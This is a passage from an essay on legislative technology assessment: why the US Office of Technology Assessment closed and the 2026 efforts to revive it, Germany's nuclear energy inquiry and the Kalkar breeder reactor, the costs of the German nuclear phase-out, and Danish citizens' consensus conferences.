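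The Senate committee also, in effect, rejected the main argument for closing the office, even as it closed it. It refused to merge the two agencies because their purposes, methods and governance were "quite different". Senator Daniel Inouye of Hawaii added that the GAO employed auditors and accountants, not scientists, and that the other agencies were about to lose funding too.

The National Academies were a poor substitute for the OTA when it came to considering whether to refuse a technology. Jon Peha, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, pointed out in 2006 that the Academies usually bring experts together to agree on a recommendation, whereas many members of Congress want to see the options and decide for themselves. A panel that has to agree will tend to drop an option that few of its members favour. The OTA could more easily keep such an option in a report because its panels did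 not have to agree.

A second complaint, probably the most common, was that the office was slow. Participants in a 2018 workshop at Georgetown University's law school recalled reports that took 18 months or more. Robert Walker, who chaired the House science committee when the office closed, later wrote that too often its reports came "well after the decisions had been made". Congress had created the office to provide early indications, but if Walker was right, its reports often came too late to help Congress decide whether to build something.

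Slowness probably lost the OTA some supporters over the years, but it does not explain why Congress ran out of patience in 1995. The office had been slow for most of its life, and Congress had kept raising its budget. The OTA also offered faster services, such as briefings, background papers and testimony, which it gave more than once a week in its busiest periods. Working faster carried its own risks. Carter's 1984 background paper on space weapons skipped the board's approval and gave critics their best complaint about the office's procedures.

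The charge of bias is harder to judge, because its political effect depended on whether members of Congress believed it. In his 1980 book *Fat City*, the journalist Donald Lambro claimed that many of the office's studies followed the interests and opinions of Senator Edward Kennedy, who had been prominent on its board. He had some evidence from the office's early years. Erica Goldman, who works on science policy at the Federation of American Scientists, went through the office's archive for the federation's *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026) and found that by 1977 the office had lost both its first director and the Republican who was second in charge of its board, and Congress had reduced its funding. Some of the people working in the office were really aides to individual board members. The board then stopped choosing staff and advisory panels, and John Gibbons, who became director in 1979,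 deliberately stayed out of party fights. By 1988 the Associated Press was calling the OTA a "nonpartisan player" in a headline.

According to a 2004 article in *The New Atlantis*, the belief that the OTA had been biased was the most important reason Republicans opposed reviving it. Peha thought such suspicion was to be expected when one party had controlled Congress for nearly all of the office's existence. But in 1995 a Republican wrote the plan to rescue the office, the prominent conservative Hyde spoke for it, and other Republicans supplied the votes it needed to pass the House. Suspicion of bias may explain the later refusals to revive the office better than it explains the closure, because the parties have moved further apart on the question since then.

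### Few enemies and no defenders

The political scientist Bruce Bimber offered a less obvious explanation in his 1996 book *The Politics of Expertise in Congress*. Experts who advise a president do well by supporting what the president wants, so their advice tends to become partisan. Experts who advise a legislature serve hundreds of members who disagree with one another, and almost any of those members may one day be able to hurt the agency, so the safest course is to take no side. Bimber therefore thought the OTA's neutrality was a strategy for survival as much as a professional ideal. For a long time it left the office with few committed enemies, but it also meant that no group in Congress owed the office anything. When the new majority looked for something to cut, few members would fight for the OTA, though many respected it.

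This helps to explain how Packard could praise the office and call for its abolition in the same speech. It is also consistent with how the OTA treated the option of not building a technology. Both sides of the missile defence dispute could use its 1985 report, but neither could claim the office as an ally.

Neutrality cannot be the whole explanation, because the Congressional Budget Office was also neutral and avoided recommendations, yet it survived. Congress seems to have kept it because it needs cost estimates to advance bills and write a budget, whereas no bill had to wait for a technology assessment. The Congressional Research Service was neutral too, but any member could call it with a question, so hundreds of offices would have noticed immediately if it had closed.

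Peter Blair, a former manager at the OTA, puts this missing role in the legislative process first among several causes. *Closing OTA* (Blair, 2013) lists three others: the office had few supporters among ordinary members, the support agencies were competing for a shrinking budget, and Republican leaders could announce the closure of an entire federal agency while giving up less than one percent of Congress's spending on itself.

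The Senate committee's reasoning reflected the competition for money, since it refused to let the Congressional Research Service absorb the OTA in order to protect the Service. The sums involved also make it plausible that closure had symbolic value. The House cut its own committees' budgets by $39.8 million, nearly twice the OTA's $22 million cost, so closing the office was useful but hardly essential to the savings. By closing it, the leadership could show that it had eliminated an agency, not just trimmed one. Even some Democrats thought Congress should set an example. *Congressional Reform* (Hamilton, 1995), a newsletter by Representative Lee Hamilton of Indiana, listed a smaller OTA among several "worthwhile reforms" in the House's version of the bill, which at that point still preserved the office's work.

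An explanation with this many causes is hard to disprove because it would fit almost any outcome. It is more useful if we separate the long-standing causes from the new ones. The OTA had never had a fixed place in the legislative process or many supporters among members, which made it easy to close. In 1995, control of Congress passed to a party that was committed to cutting the institution's budget and wanted to close at least one of its offices.

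Goldman gives most weight to one of the old weaknesses, lack of demand, and argues that the OTA closed because "too few members ever used it". Scholars of science advice hold that it must be credible, legitimate and salient (relevant to what a decision-maker needs at the time). Goldman thinks the OTA was credible and legitimate but never salient.

Houghton counted 30 to 60 committees and subcommittees that used the office each year, which seems to contradict her, but ordinary members could not order a full assessment. Only 31 senators and representatives ever served on the board. In January 1995 every committee in both houses got a new chair, and the office lost most of its established users a few months before it needed their votes. Low demand was thus partly a result of the 1972 act, whose limit on who could request assessments kept the OTA from being overwhelmed but also prevented most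 of Congress from learning what the office was for.

Goldman's explanation of why the office was weak is probably right. It is unclear whether greater use would have saved the office, because Houghton's plan came so close to succeeding that much smaller changes might have been enough. Denmark and Flanders later closed their own publicly funded assessment bodies, so the problem is not purely American.

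### Whether the office died for saying "no"

The OTA's reports set out options without recommending one, so it never formally said no to anything. It came closest on missile defence, and some Republicans did not forgive it. Two of these critics were still in the Senate in 1995. Jesse Helms had called its work on the subject "pernicious" in 1988, and Orrin Hatch had asked for an ethics investigation of the 1984 paper. The Contract with America also revived the issue by calling for a renewed effort to build missile defences. The Congressional Research Service lists complaints of bias, with missile defence as the leading example, among the criticisms that probably helped make the closure possible.

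Democrats controlled both chambers for almost all of the seven years between the 1988 report and the end of the OTA, so Republican senators who resented the report could not have closed the office if they had wanted to. After their party won a majority, closing it took less than a year. The delay is therefore weaker evidence than it looks against a link between the report and the closure. So is the fact that Congress increased the OTA's budget during that time, to an inflation-adjusted peak in 1992.

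The events of 1984 are more informative. Republicans held the Senate and the White House, and the quarrel over Carter's paper was fresh. Yet the Heritage Foundation, in attacking the paper, called for a review of the OTA's procedures and said that the office performed "an important function for Congress". At that point, the stated aim of the critics angriest about missile defence was to reform the office, not abolish it. This does not show what they would have done with full control, because a Democratic House would have protected the OTA in any case.

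The breadth of the 1995 cuts is also evidence against revenge as the main motive. The House reduced its committee staff by a third and planned to shrink the GAO and the Government Printing Office, neither of which had led the opposition to space weapons. Packard argued that the OTA duplicated other work and that closing it would save money. He may have had reasons he did not give, but Helms had openly attacked the OTA's missile reports, so a majority that wanted to punish the agency for them had little reason to hide it.

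One remaining explanation is the older fear of "technology arrestment", the charge from the early 1970s that an assessment office would hold up progress. By 1995 members had more than twenty years of reports to judge by, and the reports gave this charge little support. Houghton wrote that the OTA had "usually erred on the optimistic side" and had regularly stated its belief that technology could improve people's lives. He said much of its work concerned how institutions would have to change to accommodate new technology. Houghton was defending the office to a Republican Congress and had reason to stress its optimism. But his description fits even the 1985 report on missile defence, which offered no option of ending the research, better than Helms's does.

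The grievance over missile defence therefore seems to have lost the OTA some Republican goodwill, which may have mattered in a Senate where five votes would have changed the result. But it was probably not why Packard's subcommittee removed the money. The office had avoided recommendations for its last fifteen years so that nobody would have a reason to close it, and a majority that mostly did not object to its conclusions closed it anyway. It is unclear whether a bolder office would have lasted longer. It might have won loyal defenders among opponents of the projects it criticised, but it would have made more enemies among the promoters, who generally have more money and can point to more jobs.

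### What replaced it

Congress slowly built a substitute for the OTA inside what is now the Government Accountability Office (GAO). In 2001 it told the GAO to spend up to $500,000 on one trial assessment. Three senators asked for a study of border control technologies, and the GAO chose biometrics, the identification of people by features such as fingerprints. It followed its usual audit procedures and used the National Academies to convene 35 outside experts. In 2019 the GAO set up a separate office for technology assessment, the Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics team, and planned to expand it from 49 analysts to 140.

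The new unit was part of the GAO, which Congress used constantly, and this may make it harder to abolish than the OTA was. But it had neither a founding law nor a board of legislators from both parties. Congress had mostly directed its work through reports attached to spending bills. A draft bill published in July 2026, the *Tech FUTURES Act of 2026* (2026), would make the unit a permanent part of the GAO. The head of the GAO would appoint the unit's director after consulting the relevant committees. A companion draft, the *Tech CONNECT Act of 2026* (2026), would create a congressional science and technology adviser to direct members' questions to the right experts and do some research where no existing office could.

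Both drafts come from the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which Congress set up. When the commission published the first draft, it was still inviting legislators to sponsor it. The commission argues that lawmakers need expertise because they increasingly vote on measures "to secure U.S. biotechnology leadership". That goal is reasonable, but it is set before any assessment begins, much as the duties in the 1972 act assumed that a programme already had a goal. An adviser hired to help secure leadership in a technology might well warn that a particular product is dangerous, but would need more courage to ask whether the country should stay out of some part of the field.

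Supporters of the OTA kept trying to bring it back. In 2004 Rush Holt, a New Jersey Democrat and physicist, proposed restoring some of the capacity Congress had lost, but the House rejected his proposal 252 to 115, according to AIP's *House Rejects Rep. Holt Amendment to Establish OTA-Capability* (2004). In June 2018 a proposal to restart the office with $2.5 million lost narrowly, 217 to 195. Only 15 Republicans supported it, according to Nextgov's *Bid to revive Capitol Hill tech office fails* (2018). The following year the House passed a budget with $6 million for the OTA, but the final law included no money for it.

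The growth of the GAO's unit made it harder to argue for reviving the OTA. In 2018, Congress ordered an outside study of its need for scientific advice. The National Academy of Public Administration conducted the study and did not evaluate reopening the OTA, on the grounds that Congress had been building up the GAO since 2002. Packard's complaint about duplication was weak in 1995 but is stronger now, because Congress has since paid for the GAO to do part of the OTA's job.

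### The bill of October 2026

On 29 October 2026 Mark Takano, a California Democrat, introduced a bill to reopen the office as the Congressional Office of Technology. Three other Democrats and one Republican, Jay Obernolte of California, joined him. According to Will (2026), in *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress’ tech expertise office is underway*, the office would employ some scientists and engineers on leave from universities, industry or research institutes for up to a year, and would have to answer questions within two weeks. It would also have to coordinate with the GAO and the Congressional Research Service to avoid repeating their work. The deadline and the coordination requirement respond fairly directly to the old complaints about delay and duplication.

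Takano had introduced similar bills before, including the *Office of Technology Assessment Improvement and Enhancement Act* (2023). It would have amended the 1972 act but left most of it unchanged, so the office would have kept its old duties. The bill neither required nor forbade studies of whether to build a technology at all. It would also have required the office to provide, on request, "objective policy options" on how members could achieve their goals in science and technology policy. Members could have used that clause to seek ways to prevent a technology as readily as ways to promote it.

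The larger change would have let any member of Congress request an assessment, so a single sceptic could have proposed a study of not building something without a committee chair's support. The board would still have reviewed each request, and the office could have given priority to the subjects the board thought most important. The office would also have had to keep the number of studies requested by each party as equal as practicable. Findings of completed analyses would have become public as a matter of course, making unwelcome conclusions harder to suppress.

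The 2023 text would also have let the staff give briefings and help members draft legislation without the board's review, provided they relied on existing research and expertise. This faster service should create more of the demand that Goldman thinks the old office lacked, but it would also create more chances for a dispute like the one over Carter's paper. A two-week answer also leaves little room to consider rejecting a technology. A good analyst can summarise the known risks in that time, but working out what a country would do without the technology takes about as long as planning the technology itself.

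If the 2026 bill keeps its predecessor's wording on these points, the new office will be free to study whether to refuse a technology whenever somebody asks and the board does not object, but its sponsors have other uses in mind. Obernolte hopes for laws that address complex problems "without unnecessarily hindering innovation". In the press release from Rep. Don Beyer's office, *Reps. Takano, Beyer, Casten, Foster, and Obernolte Lead Bipartisan Coalition* (2026), Sean Casten of Illinois asks how many revolutionary technologies Congress has failed to fund "in favor of less useful dead ends". Casten wants Congress to turn down technologies that would not work well enough. An office created for that purpose would find it easier to reject a reactor that performed poorly than one that worked perfectly but was dangerous.

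The bill sets no budget, although supporters most recently asked for $6 million, less than a third of what the OTA was spending when it closed. As of early November, the bill had been introduced but had not advanced. It will lapse, as the earlier versions did, unless both chambers pass it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

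## Germany's inquiry into nuclear energy and the Kalkar breeder reactor

The German parliament, the Bundestag, can set up an inquiry commission when a subject is too large or too contested for its ordinary committees. Members of parliament and outside experts both sit on the commission and vote. It can recommend but not legislate, and its work stops when the parliamentary term ends, which mattered a good deal in this case.

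The commission on future nuclear energy policy grew out of a dispute over one reactor. German, Belgian and Dutch companies had been building the SNR 300, a prototype fast breeder, at Kalkar on the lower Rhine since 1973. Fast breeders can make more plutonium fuel than they consume. Some deputies feared that finishing the reactor would commit the country to breeders permanently. On 14 December 1978 the Bundestag agreed that construction would continue, but that nobody should start the reactor until the Bundestag had held a fundamental debate and decided again. This reservation was an incomplete stage gate, because the deputies had named themselves as the judges but had only promised the "precise criteria" they would judge by. They left the preparation to an inquiry commission.

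The Bundestag set up the commission unanimously on 29 March 1979, a day after the accident at the Three Mile Island reactor in Pennsylvania. The commission's mandate, reprinted in *Bericht der Enquete-Kommission „Zukünftige Kernenergie-Politik“* (1980), covered much more than Kalkar. One of its five tasks was to describe and assess the possibilities and consequences of giving up nuclear energy. The law that created the US Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) included no comparable task.

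### Four paths to 2030

Seven deputies and eight experts sat on the commission. At the first meeting, its chairman, the Social Democrat Reinhard Ueberhorst, asked supporters of nuclear energy to help work out an energy supply that could do without it, and asked opponents to name technical conditions under which they would accept it.

Few of the experts were neutral, but they included both supporters and opponents of nuclear power. Wolf Häfele had launched the German breeder programme at the nuclear research centre in Karlsruhe, and Klaus Knizia ran a large electricity company. Günter Altner came from the Öko-Institut in Freiburg, whose researchers had just published *Die Energiewende*, a plan for an energy supply without nuclear power. The commission usually met in private because its members thought this would help them understand one another better.

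The members first agreed on four criteria for comparing energy systems. A system should be economic, avoid adding to international tension or helping spread weapons, do as little damage as possible to health and the environment, and be compatible with a free society. The last criterion covered civil liberties and whether later generations could still change course. The members also counted it as an advantage if a decision could be revised when demand turned out higher or lower than expected, which is close to what Collingridge recommended that year.

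The commission did not combine its four criteria into a single score. A system that was better on all four was better overall, but that would rarely happen, and the members thought that weighing safety against cost was a political judgement that no model could make. They insisted that an energy system be acceptable both in its risk, meaning the probability of an accident multiplied by the damage, and in the worst damage it could do. A very unlikely catastrophe could therefore count against a reactor even if the calculated risk was small.

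The commission then worked out four "paths" for West Germany over fifty years. In 1978 the country used energy equal to 390 million tonnes of coal and had 10 gigawatts of nuclear capacity.

| Path | Energy saved by 2030 | Energy demand in 2000 and 2030 (million tonnes of coal equivalent) | Nuclear capacity in 2000 and 2030 (gigawatts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 600 and 800 | 77 and 165 |
| 2 | 28% | 445 and 550 | 40 and 120 |
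| 3 | 40% | 375 and 360 | 0 and 0 |
| 4 | 50% | 345 and 310 | 0 and 0 |

The savings are measured against the energy that consumers would have used with the technology of the time. On Path 3, one- and two-family houses would need 80 percent less heating energy, and cars half as much fuel. Path 4 took its savings from the Öko-Institut's plan and relied on twice as much renewable energy in 2030 as Path 1.

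None of the four paths required households to live more modestly. They all assumed that living space would grow from 28 to 40 square metres a person, that people would heat every room, and that the number of private cars would rise from 23 to 30 million. Nobody could therefore dismiss the paths of nuclear energy's opponents as a call for sacrifice, but all the energy savings in those paths had to come from better insulation, better machines and a shift away from heavy industry.

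Economic growth was a weaker part of the exercise. Path 1 used an official forecast of 3.3 percent a year until 2000. For Path 2, the commission calculated that the available energy would allow growth of 2 percent a year, and it gave Paths 3 and 4 the same rate. Readers therefore cannot learn from the table whether giving up nuclear energy would have slowed the economy, because the commission had assumed that growth would be no slower than in Path 2.

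The commission thought West Germany could obtain at most 500,000 tonnes of natural uranium by 2030. With ordinary reactors and no reprocessing of spent fuel, Path 1 would use 650,000 tonnes, and breeders would cut this to 390,000. Path 2 would use 425,000 tonnes without breeders, which was just about possible if the country obtained the maximum. The case for breeders like the one at Kalkar was therefore strong only if energy demand roughly doubled or uranium proved much harder to buy.

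### Deciding in 1990

Twelve of the fifteen members, including Häfele and Knizia, agreed that Germany could not yet choose between committing itself to breeders, keeping only ordinary reactors for a transitional period, and giving up nuclear energy entirely. They thought it should decide in about 1990, because by then it would know whether energy saving was working.

The twelve recommended working on both routes through the 1980s, because waiting would achieve little if the country drifted towards one of these outcomes in the meantime. Utilities could add ordinary reactors if demand required them, and engineers would continue developing breeders and build a demonstration reprocessing plant. The government would promote energy saving as strongly as it could, with stricter insulation rules, limits on the energy use of cars and appliances, and easier credit for energy-saving investments. It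 would also raise renewable energy to at least 50 million tonnes of coal equivalent by 2030. The twelve wanted to ensure that new reactors did not hinder energy saving. They also wanted engineers to make direct disposal of spent fuel ready for use, because a country that could only reprocess its waste would already be partly committed to breeders.

This was a serious attempt to prevent lock-in, but it treated the options less evenly than it appeared to. A reactor built in 1985 would be meant to run for decades, and its owners would have a strong interest in the outcome of the 1990 decision. House insulation had no comparable lobby. On the other hand, a utility that stopped ordering reactors for ten years might find that nobody could build them any more.

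The commission backed the compromise by twelve votes to three, with the three Christian Democratic deputies dissenting. They wanted about two new nuclear plants a year until 1990 and thought that keeping an option open was not enough. Three experts among the twelve, including Knizia, declared that they agreed with the dissent in substance but had voted for the majority text because it made a broad political consensus possible.

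### Whether the high-saving paths were practicable

Two of those experts, the engineers Helmut Schaefer and Adolf Birkhofer, attacked Paths 3 and 4 in detail. They wrote that the heating savings would require three quarters of all small houses to meet an insulation standard that old buildings could hardly achieve. Owners could not insulate the outside of listed façades or houses with many balconies, and the country replaced its old houses slowly. Between 1950 and 1972 it had demolished and rebuilt at most 3 percent of its pre-1918 homes.

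They also calculated that sealing houses would expose people to radiation. Building materials give off radon, a radioactive gas that collects indoors when less fresh air comes in. Cutting ventilation by 10 percent would give the average person about 3 millirem a year, compared with less than 1 from nuclear plants in normal operation. The high-saving paths would cut ventilation roughly in half. The point was clever, but it left out accidents, which were what most opponents of nuclear energy worried about.

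They warned that long forecasts are usually wrong. A German forecast of 1929, they noted, had the number of motor vehicles doubling to about two million in fifty years, but by the time they wrote, West Germany alone had more than 26 million. The warning applies to every path, including Path 1, which required utilities to complete about four large reactors every year after 2000. Energy demand in West Germany hardly grew in the 1980s. In 2024 reunified Germany used about 360 million tonnes of coal equivalent, the amount Path 3 had given for the western part alone in 2030. The comparison is rough, because statisticians now count renewable energy differently and much heavy industry has closed, but Path 1 missed by far more than Path 3 did.

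In 1981 the Christian Democrats, then in opposition, put 23 questions to the federal government. They asked whether it considered all four paths equally practicable, and whether it agreed that nobody had sufficiently examined how the different energy costs and investments would affect the economy. They also asked how a country could wait until 1990 when power stations took so long to plan. The government declined to answer the questions one by one in its reply, *Beratung des Berichts der Enquete-Kommission „Zukünftige Kernenergiepolitik“* (11 May 1981). It wrote that the commission had addressed its report to the Bundestag, and that it did not want to pre-empt the committees that were just starting to discuss it. It said it would take the report into account in its next energy programme.

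That was procedurally correct but did not help with the substance. The Bundestag partly conceded the objection that December, when it adopted the text in *Beschlußempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Forschung und Technologie* (1981). It backed the plan to keep both routes open, but noted that the paths did not give a complete picture and that jobs, financing and energy prices needed more attention. The commission had not had time to deal with costs. The Bundestag therefore had equally detailed descriptions of life with and without nuclear energy, but no cost estimate for either. The OTA's 1985 study of missile defence had the same gap.

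A second commission, which the Bundestag appointed in May 1981, tried to fill the gap. It had researchers in Zürich and Frankfurt use large models to calculate the economic effects of different energy supplies. The Bundestag's *Bericht der Enquete-Kommission „Zukünftige Kernenergie-Politik“ über den Stand der Arbeit* (1983) explains that an early election in March 1983 ended the commission's work before its members could assess the results. The staff published the material on their own responsibility.

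Two years later a Bundestag committee considered what to do with the unfinished questions. The Greens wanted a new commission and the Social Democrats wanted the government to commission studies, but each party voted with the governing parties against the other's proposal. According to the Bundestag's *Beschlußempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Forschung und Technologie* (1985), the governing parties saw no need to assess advanced reactors until the prototypes were running. Waiting is understandable if the purpose is to learn from a prototype, but it would have put the assessment after the step that the Bundestag had wanted to think about first.

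### The reservation on Kalkar

The first commission had failed to agree on whether the SNR 300 should start operating. Its members mainly worried about the Bethe-Tait accident, named after two physicists who analysed it in the 1950s. In an ordinary reactor, a melting core usually loses the arrangement that keeps the chain reaction going. The fuel in a fast breeder is much more concentrated, so a melting core could collapse into a shape that speeds up the reaction, and the burst of energy might break open the reactor vessel.

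The commission therefore asked for a review of the literature on such accidents and a risk study of the reactor, with scientists from both sides taking part. The studies were meant to establish whether the SNR 300 was as safe as a modern ordinary reactor, and whether experts could rule out, with sufficient certainty, an accident worse than its licence allowed for. The 1978 resolution had lacked these criteria.

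The Gesellschaft für Reaktorsicherheit, the country's main technical body for reactor safety, produced one risk study. Birkhofer, one of its directors, sat on both commissions. The Forschungsgruppe Schneller Brüter, a group of scientists critical of the breeder, produced a rival study. Paying sceptics for a second study was unusual, and it gave the commission's critics their own calculations. The literature review, however, came from the Karlsruhe centre that had developed the breeder.

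The second commission reported its conclusions in September 1982 in the Bundestag's *Zwischenbericht und Empfehlungen der Enquete-Kommission „Zukünftige Kernenergie-Politik“* (1982). The majority found that the risk of operating the SNR 300 was in the same range as that of ordinary reactors already in use. It recommended that the Bundestag lift its reservation and that the operators start the reactor in stages and train their staff specifically for a breeder.

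Five of the sixteen members disagreed, including the chairman, the Social Democrat Harald Schäfer. They objected that the Gesellschaft für Reaktorsicherheit had assessed a reactor with safety improvements that were not in the design then before the licensing authority. Both studies had considered only earthquakes and technical causes of accidents, leaving out sabotage, war and mistaken interventions by the staff. The minority therefore considered the probability of an accident essentially unknown and gave more weight to the worst case, in which they thought the SNR 300 could clearly do considerably more damage than an ordinary reactor.

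Both sides could claim to apply the 1980 standard, which had required both an acceptable risk and an acceptable worst case. The majority relied mainly on the risk and the minority on the worst case. The comparison also favoured the breeder, because the ordinary reactor in the study, Biblis B, had a capacity of 1,300 megawatts, roughly four times that of the SNR 300. If the two plants carried the same risk, the breeder carried about four times as much per unit of electricity. People who lived near Kalkar might reasonably have cared more about the plant's total risk, but a country planning dozens of breeders would also have had to consider the risk per unit of electricity.

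The larger disagreement was over what the commission should judge. The majority said the commission's task was to assess only safety, not cost or economic value. The minority answered that a safety comparison could not settle the matter, because people had accepted the risk of ordinary reactors in return for their electricity, and the SNR 300 needed a benefit of its own to justify its risk. They could find no such benefit, since energy demand had changed, the plant had become enormously more expensive, and commercial breeders were so far off that the country could keep the option open without running this one. They wrote that the case for the reactor from two decades earlier was largely out of date.

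On this point the minority had the better argument. A reactor can be as safe as other reactors and still not be worth starting, and the first commission had been invited to consider that conclusion. But by 1982 the reactor had been under construction for nine years, and it was easier for a majority to say yes to a narrow question about safety.

Helmut Schmidt's government fell a few days after the commission reported. On 3 December 1982 the Bundestag, led by a new majority of Christian Democrats and Free Democrats, voted to lift the reservation, which for four years had preserved parliament's power to refuse the reactor.

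### Who stopped the reactor

The builders finished the SNR 300 in the mid-1980s, but nobody ever loaded its fuel. To do so, the operators needed further permits from the state of North Rhine-Westphalia, which licensed nuclear plants on behalf of the federal government. The Social Democrats who governed the state had turned against the breeder and withheld the permits. The Chernobyl disaster of April 1986 made them even less likely to relent.

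The federal government could legally overrule the state. When the state wanted another expert opinion on what Chernobyl meant for Kalkar, the federal environment minister ordered it not to commission one. The state sued, and in May 1990 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled that the minister was entitled to give such orders. The federal government could then have pressed for the permits, though more lawsuits would probably have followed.

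On 21 March 1991 the research minister, Heinz Riesenhuber, announced the end of the SNR 300 reactor project at Kalkar. Ten years earlier, as an opposition deputy, he had signed questions that warned against delaying the reactor with a risk study. It had cost about 7 billion marks (some €3.6 billion), several times the estimate at the start of construction. A Dutch businessman later bought the site and turned it into an amusement park.

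The state government blocked the reactor, and the federal government and the companies ended the project by refusing to keep paying for it. Federal ministers blamed the state, and they were partly right. But uranium was cheap, demand was flat and the utilities had little use for breeders, so a project with eager customers might well have survived the same obstruction. The inquiry had approved the reactor after a careful procedure, and the project was later abandoned because of a licensing dispute and because there was little reason to continue. By then the reactor had been built and nearly all the money spent, so the decision was only about whether to operate it.

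### The costs of leaving nuclear energy

Germany did not make the decision planned for 1990 on schedule. The Social Democrats had decided after Chernobyl to abandon nuclear energy, and in 2000 a government of Social Democrats and Greens agreed with the utilities to close the reactors gradually. Angela Merkel's government extended the reactors' lives in 2010, but reversed course within months, after the Fukushima disaster in March 2011. It shut eight of the seventeen reactors almost immediately. The last three closed on 15 April 2023.

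On one reading, the inquiry deserves some of the credit for Germany's exit from nuclear energy. Before 1980, people who proposed doing without it were told that the country would run short of electricity. Afterwards they could point to two non-nuclear paths that a commission including the father of the German breeder had accepted as internally consistent. *Die Energiewende*, the title of the plan behind Path 4, became the usual German name for the country's move to renewable energy. The inquiry probably made an exit easier to imagine, but it is much harder to argue that it caused one, given two nuclear disasters, a large protest movement and a Green party that entered the Bundestag in 1983.

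The other reading is that the phase-out itself caused deaths. In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha used hourly data to estimate how power plants would have run if the reactors that closed after Fukushima had stayed open. They found that coal plants and imports had replaced most of the lost electricity. The 2019 version of the paper estimated that this led to about 1,100 additional deaths a year from air pollution and 36 million tonnes of additional carbon dioxide. The 2022 version estimated the cost to society at €3 to €8 billion a year, mostly from the deaths.

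In 2019, Pushker Kharecha and Makiko Sato of Columbia University estimated that Germany could still prevent about 16,000 deaths and 1,100 million tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions by 2035 by closing coal plants instead of its remaining reactors, but Germany went on to close the reactors.

Defenders of the exit reply that coal power fell anyway. In 2023 German coal plants generated roughly half as much electricity as in 2010, and renewable sources had grown by more than nuclear energy had shrunk. That is true, but the estimates concern how much faster coal could have declined. A better reply is that the same political coalition produced both the exit and the subsidies for renewable energy, so a Germany that kept its reactors might have built fewer wind turbines, though nobody can measure that very well. Defenders also point out that the European Union caps emissions from power stations, so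 extra carbon dioxide in Germany should be at least partly offset by lower emissions elsewhere, but the cap does not protect people who breathe the smoke from German coal plants.

The argument over accidents repeats the one from 1982. Jarvis and his colleagues concluded that policymakers would have to greatly overestimate the risk or cost of nuclear accidents to find the exit worthwhile. Their opponents object to averaging a catastrophe over many years in which it does not happen, and they also point to the unsolved problem of storing the waste. Even so, about a thousand deaths a year is a lot to accept to avoid an accident that may never happen, and on the published figures Germany would have done better to close its coal plants first.

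The commission calculated that West Germany would burn 77 million tonnes of coal a year for electricity in 2030 on Path 3, which gave up nuclear power, compared with 22 million on Path 2, which kept it. Only Path 4, which had the greatest energy savings and the most renewable energy, both gave up nuclear power and sharply cut coal power. The Bundestag had listed the effect of carbon dioxide on the climate among the risks it wanted researchers to compare. The inquiry had therefore worked out the alternative in enough detail to show that the harm from giving up nuclear power depended on what replaced the reactors. Governments later closed the reactors without first securing the better replacement.

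### A permanent office

Inquiry commissions had an obvious defect, because each had to start again after an election and might not restart at all. During the 1980s two further commissions considered how the Bundestag should assess technology, with the American OTA as one model. In 1990 the Bundestag opened a standing Office of Technology Assessment (TAB, from its German initials), at first for a trial period.

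The Bundestag hired the Karlsruhe nuclear research centre to run the office. The choice made some sense because the centre had an experienced department for studying the effects of technology, but Häfele had also started the breeder programme there. The Bundestag's research committee decides what the office studies, and the office sets out options for the deputies. The office can examine what giving up a technology would involve if the committee asks, whereas the 1979 commission had to do so because the Bundestag had written the task into its mandate.

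## Citizens' panels and limits on gene technology in Denmark and Switzerland

Denmark let ordinary citizens question experts and write the conclusions, whereas Germany's inquiry commissions consisted of deputies and experts. The citizens' panels were organised by the Danish Board of Technology, which parliament created in 1986 to advise it and to encourage public debate about technology. According to Heierbacher's *The Danish Board of Technology*, in about 2002 the board had some 12 staff and a government subsidy of 13 million kroner ($1.7 million) a year. Its eleven governors chose the subjects, and for 2002 they picked six from 172 suggestions. The research minister appointed all eleven, but could appoint seven of them only on the recommendation of employers, trade unions, local authorities, research councils and similar bodies.

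The Danish board's governors could take up an awkward subject without asking any legislator, whereas the American OTA needed the approval of a board of legislators and the German office needed a request from a committee. The disadvantage was that the Danish parliament had usually not asked for the advice it received. According to Heierbacher, the Danish board had to keep reminding members of parliament that it existed.

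### How a consensus conference worked

Hendriks (2005), in *Lay Citizen Deliberations*, traces the board's best-known method to a 1977 American format in which panels of experts assessed medical technologies. The Danes kept the hearing but put lay people on the panel.

To find panel members, the Danish Board of Technology at first advertised in newspapers and later wrote to people drawn at random from the population register. Applicants sent in a short letter, and the staff chose about 14 of different ages, occupations and regions, turning away people with a professional stake in the subject. The panels were mixed but not a true cross-section of Danes, since most people would not give up two weekends and a four-day conference to discuss gene technology.

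The panel spent the two weekends with a professional facilitator, learning the basics and deciding which questions the experts should answer. Organisers elsewhere copied this step, and *Consensus Conference+Method*, a short guide to running such events, includes it. Choosing the questions was probably the citizens' most important power. A panel that sets its own questions can ask why anyone needs genetically altered pigs, while a ministry that asks experts how to regulate them will get advice on regulation.

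The conference itself was open to the public. The experts answered the panel's questions on the first day, and the panel cross-examined them on the second. The members then withdrew to write, often late into the night, and tried to agree on one text. On the last day they read it aloud to the experts, politicians and journalists. The experts could correct factual errors but not change the panel's judgements.

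Lars Klüver, who directed the board for many years, wrote in *Consensus conferences and technological animals* (1998) that lay people do "as fine a job as an ethicist could" and have a political credibility that no single academic can get. The chapter is about a 1992 panel that found it entirely unacceptable to engineer new kinds of pets but ethical to alter animals to develop a cancer treatment. Klüver was hardly a neutral judge of his own method, but the panel drew a sensible distinction and was willing to reject one use of the technology.

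Panels were less able to notice what the experts had left out. At a conference on gene therapy in September 1995, experts told the panel that nobody could patent a medical treatment. That was Danish practice, but the United States had granted a broad patent on one form of gene therapy six months earlier. Even so, the board had given this panel a wide remit. The board's account, *Consensus Conference on Gene Therapy* (1995), lists among the aims a lay judgement on whether Denmark should allow gene therapy at all.

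### Animal research and irradiated food

The board held its first consensus conference in 1987, on gene technology in industry and agriculture. Several other countries, including Britain in 1994, later chose gene technology for their first conference. One explanation Marris and Joly give is that advances in genetics since the early 1980s had raised new ethical and social questions suited to debate among citizens.

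After the 1987 conference, the Danish parliament decided not to fund gene technology on animals in a research programme. It made this decision before much of an industry existed to defend the research. The decision did not ban the work, so a company or university with other money could still do it.

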